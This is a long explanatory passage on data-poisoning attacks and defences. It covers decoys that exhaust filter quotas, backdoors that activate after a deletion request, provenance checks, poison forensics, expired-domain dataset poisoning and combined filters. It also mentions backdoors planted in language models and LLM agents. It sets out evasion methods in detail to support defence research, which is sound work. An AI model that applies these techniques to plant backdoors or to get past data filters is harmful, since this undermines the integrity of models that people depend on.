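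The argument is sound, but it is less of an obstacle to defenders when the poisoned examples have wrong labels. A picture of a cat with a yellow square and the label "dog" is suspicious to anyone who knows what cats look like. That knowledge comes from outside the dataset, so it is one of the assumptions that Khaddaj and colleagues say a defender needs. Clean-label attacks are harder to detect because there are no wrong labels to find.

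Experiments on ordinary models support the claim that natural features can behave like triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports patterns that changed the predictions of unpoisoned networks. Activation Clustering gave overlapping scores to sets of clean images and sets that also included images with these patterns, and many of the purely clean sets looked more suspicious than the mixed ones.

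Other tests suggest that the problem is less common in practice. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. Their filter still separated poisoned from clean images with 99.9% accuracy instead of splitting the three natural groups. Tran and colleagues got similar results after merging cats and dogs into a class of pets. A network can give 7, 8 and 9 the same label without distinguishing between them, while a backdoor has to override what the image shows. But the attacks in these tests used conspicuous triggers that weren't designed to imitate a natural feature, so the results don't contradict the argument.

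Every filter in this section depends on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Activation Clustering assumes that poison forms the smaller of two clusters, and SCAn assumes that all classes vary in the same way. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding training examples with that feature changes the model's predictions on other examples that have it. Their method comes with a guarantee if the assumption holds, but cover samples could undermine that assumption by weakening the effect of each triggered image on the others.

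A defender may want to act on a strong natural feature even if nobody planted it. If a yellow tag makes the model classify a cat as a dog, anyone who discovers this can exploit it. But deleting the shelter's pictures would also remove legitimate examples, perhaps the only ones of some breeds. Information from outside the images can help show whether the feature was planted. For example, if all 300 pictures came from an account opened the day before, poisoning is the more likely explanation.

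## Can extra points divert the filter or postpone the attack?

An attacker can add harmless points to protect the harmful ones. Some are conspicuous decoys that use up the filter's limit on removals. Others offset the poison's effect on the model, so the attack stays dormant until someone deletes them. Several groups have demonstrated the postponed attack since 2023, but the evidence that attackers can deliberately divert a filter is still mainly arithmetic.

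### Using up the quota

Suppose a filter removes the 500 most suspicious of 10,000 training points. One attack supplied 500 of these points, which act as decoys, and a second supplied 50 that look less suspicious than the decoys but more suspicious than any clean point. The filter removes the 500 decoys and keeps the other 50 poisoned points. Without the decoys, it would have removed all 50, along with 450 clean points.

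The overall figures would hide the filter's failure against the second attack. The filter has removed 500 of 550 poisoned points, a recall of 91%, and no clean ones, but none of the points it removed came from the second attack. The 50 surviving poisoned points make up about 0.5% of the remaining data, more than Qi and colleagues needed for their backdoors on CIFAR-10.

Decoys can fill the quota only if there are at least as many of them as the filter removes. Spectral Signatures sets its quota above the maximum number of poisoned images the defender expects, so decoys can fill it only if that estimate is too low. This could easily happen when several attackers poison the same data independently.

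An attacker needs fewer decoys when the filter has a separate quota for each class. With ten classes of 1,000 points each, a 5% quota removes 50 points per class, so 50 decoys are enough if they have the same label as the poison they protect. A filter that removes every point above a fixed score has no quota for decoys to use up, but the defender then has to find a threshold without relying on the poisoned data.

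### Looking in one direction

A larger removal quota doesn't help if the filter scores images along the wrong direction. Spectral Signatures uses only the direction in which a class varies most. Suppose a class has 1,000 images, and the clean ones have a variance of 1 in every direction. The attacker places 50 decoys 10 units out in one direction and 10 harmful images 10 units out at right angles to it. The variance rises to 5.75 in the decoys' direction but only to 1.99 in the harmful images' direction. The filter therefore scores images along the decoys' direction, where the harmful images look like clean ones. With a quota of 100, it removes the 50 decoys and about 50 clean images.

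If the defender then recomputes the scores, the harmful images' direction has the largest variance, about 2.1, and a second pass finds all ten images. Activation Clustering can fail in a similar way when two attacks share a target label. With only two clusters per class, the smaller attack's images may be grouped with the clean ones until the defender removes the larger attack's images and splits the class again.

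Repeated filtering can therefore defeat decoys, but the defender has to know when to stop. A filter with a quota removes points on every pass, even if none are poisoned. In the example with 10,000 points, a second pass at 5% would catch the 50 harmful points and discard 425 clean ones, and ten passes would discard 40% of the data. The attacker can also add more decoys. Repetition does not help against poison that still looks normal once the decoys are gone, such as payload samples among cover samples.

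### Several attacks in one dataset

In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues planted seven backdoors at once in CIFAR-10 and six in GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. The triggers included small patches, faint patterns over the whole image and a single pixel. Each attack had its own target label, and no image carried two triggers. Poisoned images made up about 8% of CIFAR-10 and 10% of GTSRB. Networks trained on the poisoned data learned the backdoors together and still classified normal images well.

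The researchers then tried six existing defences. Besides Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, they tested:

- Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that images can enter after an unusually small change;
- Frequency Analysis, which trains a classifier to recognise the frequency patterns typical of triggers;
- Anti-Backdoor Learning, which removes the examples that the network learns fastest;
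- Cognitive Distillation, which looks for images where a very small part determines the network's response.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 average attack success | GTSRB accuracy | GTSRB average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 81.1% | 97.1% | 89.2% |
| Neural Cleanse | 91.8% | 81.1% | 97.1% | 89.2% |
| Activation Clustering | 91.8% | 83.2% | 97.8% | 88.8% |
| Spectral Signatures | 90.8% | 46.4% | 96.6% | 80.8% |
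| Frequency Analysis | 9.8% | 28.5% | 97.4% | 73.9% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 90.7% | 63.9% | 97.1% | 86.2% |
| Cognitive Distillation | 91.0% | 67.2% | 97.1% | 81.7% |
| BaDLoss | 88.4% | 8.0% | 94.8% | 10.3% |

On CIFAR-10, Frequency Analysis discarded so much data that the final model did no better than guessing.

BaDLoss, the researchers' own method, uses the fact that networks learn some backdoors faster than normal images and others more slowly. The defender adds 250 images known to be clean, trains a network for 30 passes through the data and records every image's loss after each pass. If $\ell_i$ is the list of losses for image $i$, and $N_i$ is the set of the 50 clean images with the most similar lists, the score is essentially

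$$s_i = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \ell_i - \ell_j \rVert_2$$

The defender discards the 40% of images with the highest scores and trains a new network. The score measures unusual learning in either direction, so it doesn't require all the attacks to look alike.

BaDLoss discards about 20,000 CIFAR-10 images to catch roughly 4,000 poisoned ones. Spectral Signatures, Anti-Backdoor Learning and Cognitive Distillation each removed only 15% of the data, so part of BaDLoss's advantage may come from discarding more images. Alex and colleagues also warn that BaDLoss may discard too many images from rare classes, and that an attacker could design poisoned images whose losses follow those of clean ones.

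The study shows interference between attacks, but none of them was designed to protect another. When one blended pattern was the only attack on CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures held its success rate to 1.9%, but the same pattern reached 99.8% alongside the other attacks. Those attacks could not have used up the filter's removal quota. If the quota was 15% of the whole dataset, it was nearly twice the total poison, and if each class had its own quota, attacks with different target labels would not have competed for it.

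Masking may explain why Neural Cleanse failed on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse compares each class with the median class, and seven of the ten classes were targets, so the median class was probably poisoned too. This explanation is weaker for GTSRB, where only six of 43 classes were targets. The attacks also affected one another when no defence was used. On GTSRB, the single-pixel trigger worked 1% of the time by itself and 93% of the time with the others, perhaps because a patch in the same corner had trained the network to respond to that area.

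These results also depend on details of the test. Against Spectral Signatures, a lone patch attack succeeded 89% of the time here but about 1% of the time in the tests by Qi and colleagues. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, ran over 3,000 experiments, and found that how well a defence works varies substantially with the set-up.

Other studies also found that several backdoors can coexist, though they sometimes interfere with one another. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) used up to ten triggers and found that some overwrote others. None of the four removal methods they tested fully eliminated any of the ten. *Coward* (2025) found that backdoors planted one after another tend to coexist if they share a target label and interfere if they don't. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities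 in LLMs* (2025), three trigger phrases in one language model did not significantly affect one another.

Removing one backdoor can disable others. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted two to four backdoors in a language model that acts through software tools. They then trained the model to behave normally in response to one of the triggers, which also disabled 52 of 60 other backdoors. This method cleans the model rather than its training data, so the result doesn't show whether repeated filtering would find the hidden examples.

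### Poison that waits for a deletion request

Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask a company to delete their data, and the company's duty to comply may extend to models trained on that data. *Machine unlearning* means updating a model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. The simplest way is to delete those examples and retrain the model from scratch.

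Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Poison*, showed how an attacker can postpone an attack. The attacker adds two sets of images to the training data. The poison makes the model misclassify one photograph, and the camouflage offsets the poison. A model trained on both sets classifies the photograph correctly. Later the attacker asks the company that trained the model to delete the camouflage, and the model retrained without it misclassifies the photograph.

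Suppose the clean model's score for the correct label is 2 higher than its score for the attacker's label. The poison reduces this lead by 3 and the camouflage increases it by 3, so the lead stays at 2. Deleting the camouflage lowers it to −1, and the model then predicts the attacker's label. The attacker also controls the timing. In an example from the paper, a social media platform's filter starts to classify a damaging image of a politician as safe just before an election.

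In the simplest case, the loss is $-y f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the model's output and $y$ is 1 or −1. Two copies of an image with opposite labels then contribute $-f(x)$ and $f(x)$, which cancel exactly for every model. But the same image with two labels is easy to spot, so Di and colleagues mainly used correctly labelled images from the photograph's true class. They altered these images slightly so that training on them pushes the model in the direction that would teach it the photograph's correct label.

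They tested six neural networks on CIFAR-10, with poison and camouflage each equal to 0.6% of the clean set, or about 300 images. Each network had five runs:

| Network | Photograph misclassified after deletion | Already misclassified before deletion | Attack worked as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| VGG-16 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-34 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
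| MobileNetV2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The second column counts only runs in which the poison worked. With so few runs, the differences between networks are uncertain. The attack also worked on a linear classifier and on Imagenette and Imagewoof, two sets of larger photographs. On these two sets, it required changing about 13% of the training images, and the poison worked in at most half the runs.

An attacker can compensate for a low success rate by trying different random choices privately and submitting a set that works. If one attempt in five succeeds, ten attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. The attacker needs to know the type of network and compute gradients on a similar trained model, although some attacks also transferred to other types of network.

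The camouflage keeps tests of the model from revealing the poison. It isn't needed to get the images past a distance-based filter, because the poison and camouflage images both lie about as far from their class averages as clean images do.

### Backdoors that activate after deletion

Later attacks used deletion to activate backdoors, and they needed less access. *ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) needs no access to the model. It creates cover samples by adding a little random noise to images with the trigger and keeping the correct labels. In large enough numbers, these samples suppress the backdoor almost completely. The models passed three backdoor detectors when there were five cover samples for every payload sample, but with only one, all three detected a standard patch backdoor on CIFAR-10.

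This attack takes a lot of data. The payload equalled 1% to 10% of the clean set, depending on the trigger, and the cover samples were five times as numerous, at 5% to 50%. On CIFAR-10, the attacker would have to request the deletion of 2,500 to 25,000 cover images.

*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced that number to 250. Every image keeps its correct label, and the attacker deletes only images they submitted. Two neural networks generate the trigger images and the camouflage, after being trained against a substitute model that goes through both training and deletion.

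| Attack | Dataset | Attack success before deletion | Attack success after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alam and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 17.9% | 99.3% |
| Alam and colleagues | GTSRB | 6.6% | 96.5% |
| Alam and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 9.2% | 93.8% |
| Alam and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet | 11.6% | 95.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8.9–13.7% | 87.0–89.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ImageNet-10 | 10.7–14.4% | 80.3–82.1% |

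The ranges for Zhao and colleagues cover three unlearning methods. It is puzzling that deleting 250 images raised the backdoor's success so much, because those images are only a sixth of the camouflage on CIFAR-10, and training with a third less camouflage from the start gave only 22% success. Some unlearning methods push the model away from the deleted images instead of just leaving them out, which could explain a larger jump. But success also reached 89% with a method that retrains the affected part of the system without the deleted images, so this explanation seems incomplete.

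*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes an attacker who asks for ordinary, unaltered images to be deleted, having hidden a weak trigger in copies of some of them, across several classes. Deleting the unaltered versions strengthens the link between the trigger and the target class. Zhao and colleagues object that a company should honour deletion requests only for records the requester submitted.

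Attackers can also use deletion requests for other purposes. In *Data Duplication* (2025), the attacker submits copies of other people's data and then requests their deletion. The originals remain, so the model still behaves as if it had been trained on the deleted data, and the company looks dishonest. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that for certain tasks, an attacker can use deletion requests to reconstruct almost the whole dataset, even if the company retrains perfectly.

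### What can the defender do about deletions?

Filtering the data again after a deletion should help against the attack by Alam and colleagues, because the deletion leaves an ordinary backdoor. In tests by Qi and colleagues, SPECTRE found far more of the payload when there were no cover samples. To do this, the defender has to keep the training data and retrain the model after filtering.

Filtering a second time is less promising against the attack by Di and colleagues, because their poison resembles clean images with or without the camouflage. They accept that the gradient-based filter of Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, which stops the poisoning method they build on, may also stop their attack. But filtering can itself trigger the attack if it removes the camouflage and leaves the poison. Removing equal shares of both at random did not reliably trigger it, but a filter does not remove images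 at random. Defenders therefore need to test the model after filtering as well as after deletions.

Tests after deletion have a good chance of finding a backdoor that works on 90% of inputs with the trigger, since existing detectors were built for such backdoors. They are much less likely to find an attack on a single photograph, which leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that ordinary tests of unlearning methods usually delete randomly chosen examples. These tests don't cover either case well, because an attacker chooses which examples to delete.

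Testing a model only after a deletion can also miss a backdoor that has already been erased. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that works from the start and that the attacker later erases by requesting a deletion. To investigate such an attack, a company would need saved copies of its earlier models.

A company could also examine deletion requests together. A request for 2,500 images stands out, but an attacker could spread requests for 250 images over many accounts and several months. Inspecting the images would reveal little if they are unaltered, as in the attack by Arazzi and colleagues. Searching the remaining training set for near-copies of them might still find the images that carry the trigger.

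Refusing a suspicious deletion request may be illegal. The company could instead honour it and remove everything else from the same contributor, which would delete the poison along with the camouflage. This requires records of who supplied each image, and it fails if the attacker submitted the poison from a different account.

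## Does knowing where the data came from help to find hidden poison?

The provenance of a training example is the record of where it came from and who has changed it. It might include the account or device that supplied the example, the time it arrived and the version of the device's software. A defender can use these records to test all the examples from one source together, so poisoned points from the same source can no longer hide one another. This is much less effective if the attacker spreads the poison over many sources or gets it into a source the defender trusts.

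### Why a source is easier to test than a point

Suppose 100 sources supply 1,000 training points each, and 500 of the 100,000 points are poisoned. If all 500 come from one source, they make up half of that source's data. The defender can delete that source's data, retrain the model and compare it with the original. The deletion removes all the poison and only 500 clean points.

If five poisoned points come from each source instead, deleting any one source leaves the other 495 in place. The model will behave much as before, and no source will look worse than the others.

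The same difference appears if an expert who can recognise the poison checks 20 random points from each source. The expert will find about ten poisoned points in either case. In the first case, all ten come from one source, so the defender can discard the rest of that source's data without checking it. In the second, they come from about ten different sources, so the defender learns little about where the other 490 are.

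Testing by source can also reveal the effect of duplicates, which removing examples one at a time can miss. If the training data contains two copies of a mislabelled photograph, removing either one seems to have no effect because the other remains. If one account supplied both copies, deleting its data removes both.

### Removing one source at a time

In 2017, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed what they believed was the first filter to use provenance. They assume that the attacker controls some sources but cannot forge the records. In the simpler version, the defender also has a set of trusted examples. The defender then

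1. groups the untrusted data by source;
2. trains one model on all the untrusted data and another without the first source;
3. tests both models on the trusted examples;
4. deletes the source permanently if the model trained without it is more accurate;
5. repeats this for each of the other sources.

Baracaldo and colleagues tested the method on simulated devices that each supplied either only clean data or only poisoned data. They compared it with a calibrated version of Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), which uses a trusted set to test points individually. The table shows the accuracy of a support vector machine on artificial data with two features, when each device supplied 70 points.

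| Devices compromised | Trained on clean points only | No filter | Filter by source | RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.9% | 87.8% | 88.0% | 90.1% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 67.6% | 79.2% | 72.8% |
| 30% | 93.0% | 51.0% | 72.8% | 52.2% |
| 50% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 59.8% | 50.0% |

Filtering by source helped most when point-by-point testing had almost stopped working. But it recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and with little poison it did worse than RONI. With 50 points per device and 10% of devices compromised, it reduced accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%, probably because it removed uncompromised devices. Removing such a device can raise the measured accuracy by chance, and the defender then loses all of its data.

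The method also needed a lot of trusted data. In a test with ten honest devices and two compromised ones, it needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no filter, and came close to perfect detection with 280. In a test on handwritten digits, 150 trusted examples gave nearly perfect results, but there were only 120 training points, so a defender could simply train on the trusted examples instead.

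*Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up, reduces the role of chance. The defender first repeats the test with batches from the trusted set to measure how much accuracy changes when honest data are removed. A source then fails only if its removal raises accuracy by more than the average of these changes plus one standard deviation. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 16% of honest sources would still fail. A stricter threshold would spare more of them but miss more poison.

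The follow-up also covers datasets with many sources, where removing one may change accuracy too little to measure. The defender picks 10 to 20 sources at random, trains on them with and without the suspect source, and averages the difference in accuracy over several trials. In the first case above, the 500 poisoned points are 0.5% of the full dataset. When the suspect source is added to ten others, they are 500 of 11,000 points, or 4.5%.

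### What if no data can be trusted?

Without trusted examples, the defender has to test the models on data that may also contain poison. Baracaldo and colleagues split each source's data at random into a training half and an evaluation half. When they test a source, they remove its data from both halves.

They use a simple classifier, which separates points by a single number, $x$, to show why the defender needs to delete a source from the evaluation data as well as the training data when testing it. The true boundary is at 0, and clean points above it mostly belong to class 1. A compromised source adds 30 points above 0 labelled as class 0, 20 of them at $x = 1$, and the learned boundary moves to 2.84. Deleting the source from the training half brings the boundary back to −0.20. But the source's points at $x = 1$ in the evaluation half now count as errors, so measured accuracy falls from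 82% to 78% and the source seems useful. When the defender deletes the source from both halves, accuracy rises from 82% to 93%, so the source fails the test.

This version can handle less poison. In the 2018 experiments, it improved the handwritten-digit classifier when less than 25% of the data was poisoned, but at 25% the classifier did no better than it did without a filter.

### One attacker with several sources

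Masking can also occur between sources. In another example from the 2018 paper, device A adds 40 mislabelled points at $x = 5$ and device B adds 40 at $x = 2.5$, which together move the boundary to 4.54. When the defender removes A, the boundary moves back towards 0, and B's points in the evaluation half change from correct to wrong. Accuracy falls from 89% to 78%, so A passes the check. B can also cause swamping by placing points just beyond the shifted boundary so that removing an honest device seems to improve the model.

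Device B still fails its own test, because its points look like ordinary poison. Baracaldo and colleagues therefore suggest testing the other devices again whenever one fails. The number of tests then grows with the square of the number of sources. With 100 sources, the defender might need about 5,000 tests instead of 100.

Retesting helps only if at least one source fails the first test. If two accounts submit the same mislabelled photograph, deleting either account changes nothing because the other copy remains. Both accounts pass, and the defender has no reason to retest them.

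The approach relies on sources being hard for an attacker to control. This is plausible for sensors in different factories but not for free online accounts. An attacker who opens 100 accounts can put five poisoned points in each, as in the second case above.

The defender can respond by grouping the data differently, for example by location, software version or the date an account was opened. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues expect an attacker to compromise many sensors of the same model, in which case grouping sensors by model would help. But a defender who tries many groupings will find some that look suspicious by chance, and an attacker can open accounts gradually so that they don't share a date.

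### Tracing a failure back to its cause

Filtering by source relies on the model becoming more accurate when the poison is removed. Backdoors and targeted attacks barely affect overall accuracy, so deleting their source will seem to make no difference. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the misclassification from a successful attack as the test. The defender needs the model, all the training data, the misclassified input and the wrong label the model gave it.

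The method divides the training data into two clusters according to how each example would change the model's parameters. It then estimates how the model would behave without one of the clusters. Retraining would take too long, so the defender adjusts the existing model until it gives every label equal probability on that cluster, while still fitting the rest of the data. Let $x_a$ be the misclassified input, $y_a$ the wrong label, $F$ the original model and $F^-$ the adjusted one. The cluster counts as innocent if

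$$\ell(F^-(x_a), y_a) \le \ell(F(x_a), y_a)$$

If removing a cluster does not lower the model's confidence in the wrong label, the defender treats the cluster as innocent and sets it aside. The defender then divides the remaining data again and repeats the process until no more innocent clusters can be found.

In a test with a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, the original model's average loss on the wrong label was 0.09, which corresponds to about 91% confidence in that label. Removing an innocent cluster reduced the loss to 0.02, or 98% confidence. Removing the poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91, or about 0.1% confidence.

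Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, including clean-label attacks and a backdoor in a malware detector. At least 98.4% of the points the method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poison. The poison it missed seems to have had little effect. For a backdoor triggered by eyeglasses, removing only the missed images reduced attack success by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for an equal number of randomly chosen poisoned images.

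Older filters can miss most of the poison even when the defender already knows about a failure. When Shan and colleagues used Spectral Signatures to investigate the malware backdoor, it found 15.1% of the poison with 2.1% precision. Their own method found 98.2% with 99.2% precision.

They also tested attackers who knew the full method and the training data. The table shows the results for a backdoor in a face recognition model. Helper points are points the attacker adds between the poisoned and clean clusters to disrupt the clustering.

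| Attempt to evade | Attack success | Precision | Poison found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Make poison resemble clean data | 28.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| Add 1,000 helper points | 64.3% | 96.3% | 99.1% |
| Add 10,000 helper points | 21.0% | 94.1% | 98.7% |
| Split poison into two groups | 97.1–98.3% | 97.3–98.2% | 96.9–97.9% |

The first row of attempts shows the strongest disguise with which the attack still worked at all. Disguises and helper points weakened the attack much more than they weakened the investigation. Splitting the poison into two groups hardly weakened the attack, but the groups could not move far enough apart because all the points still trained the model on the same trigger.

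The method also withstood Tang and colleagues' attack, which uses cover samples, with precision and the share of poison found falling by less than 4%. Grouping examples by their effect on the model's parameters still separated poisoned images from clean ones. These tests did not include the stronger attack by Qi and colleagues.

The method groups points by effect, so it doesn't need information about their sources. It could in principle find poison that came five points at a time from 100 accounts. But the defender needs provenance records to find out who was responsible. If nearly all the identified points came from one supplier, the defender can drop that supplier. If they came from every supplier, it is more likely that someone broke into the system after the data arrived, or that one person controls the accounts.

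The method can be used only after someone notices a failure, and it finds only the poison that caused that failure. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could design a failure that makes an innocent supplier look guilty. They recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, extend this kind of investigation to federated learning, where contributors train on their own data and send in only changes to the model. The defender never sees the contributors' examples, so the method tries to identify the malicious contributors instead.

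### Searching from a few confirmed examples

After an investigation, a defender may have a few examples that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. SAGE, a method by Han and colleagues, uses such examples to look for more. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, it used 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

With so few examples, an ordinary classifier would just memorise them. Han and colleagues instead train a network on a separate dataset to place similar images close together, and leave it unchanged when they clean the suspect data. Each suspect image $i$ gets the score

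$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} w_{ij}\, g_j}{\sum_{j \in G} w_{ij}}$$

where $G$ is the verified set, $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and the weight $w_{ij}$ grows rapidly with the similarity between images $i$ and $j$. The filter removes images that score at least 0.5. Suppose an image has weights of 5 and 4 with the two verified poisoned images, and its weights with the 20 clean images add up to 6. Its score is 9/15, or 0.6, and the filter removes it.

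The same example shows how much the filter depends on the expert verifying images correctly. If the expert had mistaken the second poisoned image for a clean one, the score would be 5/15, or 0.33, and the filter would keep the suspect image. Han and colleagues did not test the effect of such mistakes. Defences that rely on a clean reference set can fail when even a small part of that set is poisoned. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) reports attack success above 80% in such cases.

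The choice of clean examples matters too. When Han and colleagues picked them at random instead of evenly from every class, they needed about five verified poisoned images instead of two to find most of the poison. The filter also mistakenly removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images, up from about 200.

SAGE was less effective outside the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 images in 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but this still reduced attack success from 30% to 10%. Against four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, it reduced attack success from around 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

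The method assumes that the verified poison resembles the rest of the poison. An attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, though each one would then have less effect. If this halved the two weights in the example, the score would fall to 4.5/10.5, or 0.43, and the image would stay. Han and colleagues identify this as the most fundamental way to attack SAGE, but have not tested it. An attacker could also exploit the assumption by running several unrelated attacks, since a defender who has confirmed examples from only one of them may not recognise the others.

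### What does a signature prove?

All uses of provenance depend on records that the attacker can't change. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes a system that protects both data and records with cryptography. The creator of a dataset computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. They put the hash and a description of the data in a file called a manifest, then sign the manifest with a private key. Before training, a developer checks the signature with the matching public key, then recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one.

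A manifest can also point to the manifests of earlier datasets, software and models, so a developer can trace a finished model back to everything that went into it. Stokes and colleagues store manifests in a public ledger, which preserves their order of publication.

If the signing keys are secure, signature checks prove who signed the data and that nobody has changed it since. They stop an attacker from secretly altering a dataset during download or after breaking into the server that stores it. But a dataset that already contained poison when its creator signed it will pass every check. Stokes and colleagues say that signing prevents only one class of data poisoning.

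The 2018 paper by Baracaldo and colleagues gives an example of poisoned data whose record of origin is accurate. A regulator puts sensors around factories to train a model of which emissions cause bad air. A factory manager releases a harmful chemical next to a sensor on days when the air is expected to be good, so that the model doesn't link the chemical to pollution. The sensor measures the chemical correctly and signs the measurement, so checking the signature doesn't expose the attack. Testing the factory's data as a group might still reveal it.

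### When a reputable source supplies the poison

A web address is a weak form of provenance, because the page behind it can change hands. To test what an attacker could achieve by buying expired domains, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. The model gave one chosen image the attacker's label in 60% of trials. In another test, they made a safety filter classify a chosen image as indecent more than 90% of the time. Neither test changed the captions or addresses in the dataset's list.

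A hash of each original image would reveal that the image had been replaced, but only two of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues originally studied came with cryptographic hashes of their images. Both were among the oldest, and almost none of the tools for downloading them checked the hashes. Most of the ten have since added integrity checks, but three large datasets released after the study first appeared did not include hashes.

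Strict checks also reject harmless changes. By August 2022, about 183 million of the roughly 408 million images in LAION-400M no longer closely matched the versions collected by November 2021. Carlini and colleagues looked at a few thousand of the affected domains and found none that seemed malicious. Resizing an image or saving it in another format changes its hash, so a developer who insisted on exact matches would have lost at least 45% of the dataset. The COYO-700M dataset uses fingerprints that ignore small changes, but an attacker can design an image to match one.

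Missing records make poisoning harder to investigate afterwards. Nobody had saved the original LAION-400M images, so Carlini and colleagues had to compare numerical summaries of the images' content. They still had the originals for a smaller dataset, Conceptual Captions, and could check whether each file was identical to the original.

Hashes would not detect a malicious edit made just before Wikipedia's periodic snapshot. The snapshot is a genuine copy of Wikipedia at that moment, so its signature would cover the malicious edit too. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying the articles in a random order, or waiting before including new edits so that moderators have time to reverse bad ones.

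Labels can come from a different source than the examples, and an attacker can exploit that source separately. Makers of malware detectors often collect files and labels from VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus programs on whatever the public submits. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* that small changes to a file can reverse the antivirus programs' verdict while the file looks much the same to a machine-learning detector. The detector then learns the wrong label for files of that kind.

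The researchers simulated a labelling service with 13 antivirus programs and trained eight detectors on its labels. With poison equal to 0.06% of the training data for each target, the detectors misclassified 92% of the chosen files on average. A standard measure of their overall performance fell by at most 0.15 percentage points. Even with the best of six defences, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on average.

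Tests on VirusTotal itself supported only part of this result. Yang and colleagues could make harmless files look malicious by the thresholds that dataset builders commonly use. Far fewer programs flagged malware after it was altered, but Yang and colleagues describe this only as a potential risk.

Provenance may still help here if the records show who submitted each file. Grouping the files by submitter could put the poisoned ones together, unless the attacker used many accounts. A dataset that names only VirusTotal as the source of each file can't be grouped this way, and removing VirusTotal as a source would remove most of the labels, including the correct ones.

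## Do several filters together find what one misses?

Several filters find more poison than one if they miss different poisoned points. Combining them can work well against attackers who ignore the filters, but an attacker who knows them all can look for points that pass every one. Combined filters also tend to discard more clean data. TraceGuard, a recent method that combines six measurements, removed nearly all the poison in 19 test attacks but almost none in some later tests.

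### What the arithmetic promises

Suppose three filters each miss 20% of the poison, and their failures are independent. If the defender removes every point that any filter flags, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the poison survives. But this rule also removes more clean data. Five independent filters that each discard 5% of clean data together discard 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. To keep the total at 5%, the defender would have to set each filter to discard only about 1%, and each would then catch less poison.

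The defender can also require more agreement before removing a point. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) compares majority voting with a consensus rule, under which every filter has to flag an example. For three independent filters that each remove 80% of the poison and 5% of the clean data, the rules give:

| Remove a point if | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|
| any filter flags it | 99.2% | 14.3% |
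| at least two filters flag it | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| all three filters flag it | 51.2% | 0.01% |

Majority voting beats a single filter on both measures here. But if all three filters always make the same mistakes, every row becomes 80% and 5%, and the second and third filters add nothing.

An attacker can put all the poison where every filter fails, so that even the strictest rule removes none of it. For example, Koh and colleagues' tight clusters of poison got past five different filters, though the defender used only one at a time. A second filter still helps if it further limits where the attacker can put poison, as the slab filter does when added to the L2 filter.

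### Do real filters fail independently?

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three detectors of images that an attacker alters to fool a trained network. This is a different problem from poisoning, but the combination works in the same way. Fooling the undefended network took an average change of 0.11 per image (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes). Fooling the network and all three detectors took 0.18, still too small a change to see.

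The three detectors often missed the same images. Images built to fool either of the first two also fooled the third at least 92% of the time, although the third had been developed separately and worked differently. Images built to fool the third fooled the other two only about 20% of the time.

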